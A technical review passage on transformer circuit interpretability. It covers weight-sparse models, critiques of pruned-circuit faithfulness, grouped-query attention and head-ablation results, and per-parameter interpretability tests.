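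Retraining changes the circuits as well as shrinking them. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, only 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same in the original and retrained versions of GPT-2. The pairs of tokens that each head connected overlapped by 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. A circuit in the retrained model therefore only partly shows how the original does the task.

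### Setting most weights to zero

A more drastic approach is to remove most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

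Their nodes are much smaller than heads. Each is a single neuron, a single channel inside a head, or a point where a component reads or writes one number of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, and found a circuit for each by training a mask over the nodes and mean-ablating every node outside the circuit. At any given level of task performance, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that predicted its training data equally well.

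In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works like this:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP layer computes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value.
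3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies the second number, whose sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

A second circuit decides whether a list should end with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This suggests that long nested lists should cause mistakes. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give 0.04, so with a threshold of 0.1 the model would treat the long nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete, unpruned model does fail on long nested lists, as do dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made the unpruned model close a flat list with two brackets.

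### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Better software and training methods could save part of this, but graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never match dense ones in efficiency. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to reach the level of the 2020 model GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models.

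They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the activations of either model into those of the other before every attention and MLP layer. For a double-quoted string, they changed one activation in the sparse model to the value it would have if the string were single-quoted. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers. The experiment shows that the bridges can translate an edit from one model to the other, but it doesn't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

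Without bridges, there is less reason to expect dense and sparse circuits to match. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. When 75 per cent of the sparse version's weights were zero, the connections in its circuits overlapped little with those in the dense circuits, sometimes hardly more than chance. The ten most important heads seemed to overlap much more, but only because a fixed rule broke ties in their scores. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

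Making neuron activity sparse may involve a smaller trade-off. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) lets only the most active neurons in each MLP layer contribute. It reports compact circuits whose neurons mostly have one meaning each, and finds that a moderately wider model can make up for extreme sparsity.

### Interpretable but unfaithful?

Gao and colleagues' circuits are small partly because the mask training looks for small circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, with a less consistent advantage on a third. The circuits also looked easy to understand, but four experiments suggested that they didn't show what the model was doing:

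- **A nonsense task.** Drori searched for a circuit that follows a sentence about a woman with "when" and one about a man with "is", as in "when leo went to the woods, is". About 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for predicting "he" or "she".
- **Missing attention.** To choose "he" or "she", one head in the full model attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. It still worked, because the circuit had kept only values that respond to names and almost nothing else.
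- **Changed roles.** One node detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.
- **Wrong generalisation.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori pruned using only prompts that named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. Of 100 runs, 77 reached the required performance, and many of these had learned the wrong rule. They failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right on 81 per cent of such prompts.

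The nonsense task is the clearest warning. Training on ordinary stories would not teach a full model to continue sentences this way, so the search must have created the behaviour by choosing what to remove. Layer normalisation can contribute, because pruning shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation then scales up whatever is left. As a result, a few nodes with a weak effect in the full model can determine the answer. When Drori held the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger. Holding them fixed improved generalisation in one model but made it worse in another.

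Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original work. With mean ablation, Drori's pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter who seems to have worked on the original experiments replied that, in their experience, mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence of changed roles very crisp. It is therefore unclear how badly the problem affects Gao and colleagues' own circuits.

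Gao and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which each supposedly irrelevant node takes on values from other texts instead of staying at its average. They defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt its performance far more often than help it. That is reasonable for an arbitrary set of ablations, but mask training searches for the sets that help. Their better evidence is that removing a circuit from the full model severely harms performance on the task, and that they used the bracket circuit to correctly predict new mistakes in the unpruned model.

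Drori concludes that the problem is the pruning method, not sparse training itself. The next step would be to find a more faithful pruning method and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Another commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to restore, much as Braun and colleagues do when they split a model's weights.

### Heads that share keys and values

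Grouped-query attention saves memory when a model runs, and as a side effect it may make some models' circuits more concentrated. In GPT-2, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key–value heads per layer, so six query heads share each key–value head. These six heads can attend to different tokens, but they all copy from the same values.

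Sharing key and value heads among query heads also removes edges from the head-level graph. If each query, key and value counts as a separate input, 12 ordinary heads have 36 inputs, while 12 query heads with two key–value heads have 16. These edges are gone before training begins, so their absence is not evidence of what the model has learned.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to ablate, starting with the most important, to remove 80 per cent of performance on each task.

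| Model | Indirect objects | Copying repeated tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M can't do the copying task, so its figure there means little. For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper also gives a figure of eight.)

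The difference is large, but these numbers measure how easily a task breaks, not how many heads it needs. A chain of 100 steps fails if any one of them is missing. One ablation can also remove more in Qwen, because ablating a key–value head disrupts every query head that shares it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each key–value head is shared by half the query heads in a layer.

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both indirect objects and facts was in the first layer. Ablating it could disrupt almost anything the model does, much as removing the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small does. Venkatesh's controls did no harm, but they ablated heads in other layers, so they can't rule this out. Ruling it out would require checking whether ablating the critical head leaves unrelated tasks intact.

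Comparing two model families also cannot isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods too. Venkatesh acknowledges that this would require matched models, trained with and without shared keys and values. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that computes all of a layer's keys and values from one compressed vector. All five of its induction heads are in the same layer. The paper proposes compression as the cause, but only as a hypothesis.

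### Small circuits in a full graph

Even if sparse training makes every task's circuit smaller, the merged graph still fills up as more tasks are added, only more slowly, unless some components are not used by any task.

Sparse attention leaves most heads inactive for any given token. In 64 tokens, a head can connect 2,080 pairs of positions, each through a gate. If 0.22 per cent of the gates are open, each head averages fewer than five open gates, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small together average about ten per token. At least 134 heads would then pass nothing to a typical token. But different heads may be active on different text, and the researchers did not measure how many are ever used. They also left the MLP layers dense.

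In a weight-sparse model, the full graph of weights is sparse, and training determines which edges it contains. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the positions of the nonzero weights takes about 11 bits each, or about 11 million bits for a model with a million of them. The full head-level graph takes no bits to record, because the architecture determines its edges.

If we group the weights back into heads and MLP layers, though, much of this sparsity disappears. Gao and colleagues mostly used a residual stream of 2,048 numbers and heads with 16 channels, so each of a head's four matrices has 32,768 entries. If one in 1,000 is nonzero, a head writes to about 33 of the 2,048 numbers, and a later head's query reads about 33. If the positions were random, these two sets would overlap about 41 per cent of the time. An MLP layer four times as wide as the stream would have about 16,800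 nonzero input weights, or eight for each number in the stream, so it would read from practically every head. Trained weights aren't random, but the calculation shows that a model can have extremely sparse weights and still have a dense head-level graph.

The sparse weights are easier to follow in some places than in others. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string-closing circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could have understood these units without starting from the task. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and 59 other units left out of the circuit's description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without task-specific prompts.

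In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights make sense across all of a model's usual text. They removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where this changed the predictions. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.001, the rule accounts for 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply cuts the increase to 0.0095, 5 per cent of the effect lies outside the rule. A weight passed if its rule accounted for at least 75 per cent of the effect, with at most 25 per cent outside it, reliably across ten new samples of text. The rule also had to apply to no more than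 half of all tokens.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

This is better evidence about the whole model than a small task circuit, because nobody chose a task first. Sparse training made weights several times more likely to have a simple description. But these descriptions are rules for when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights tested had no rule that passed.
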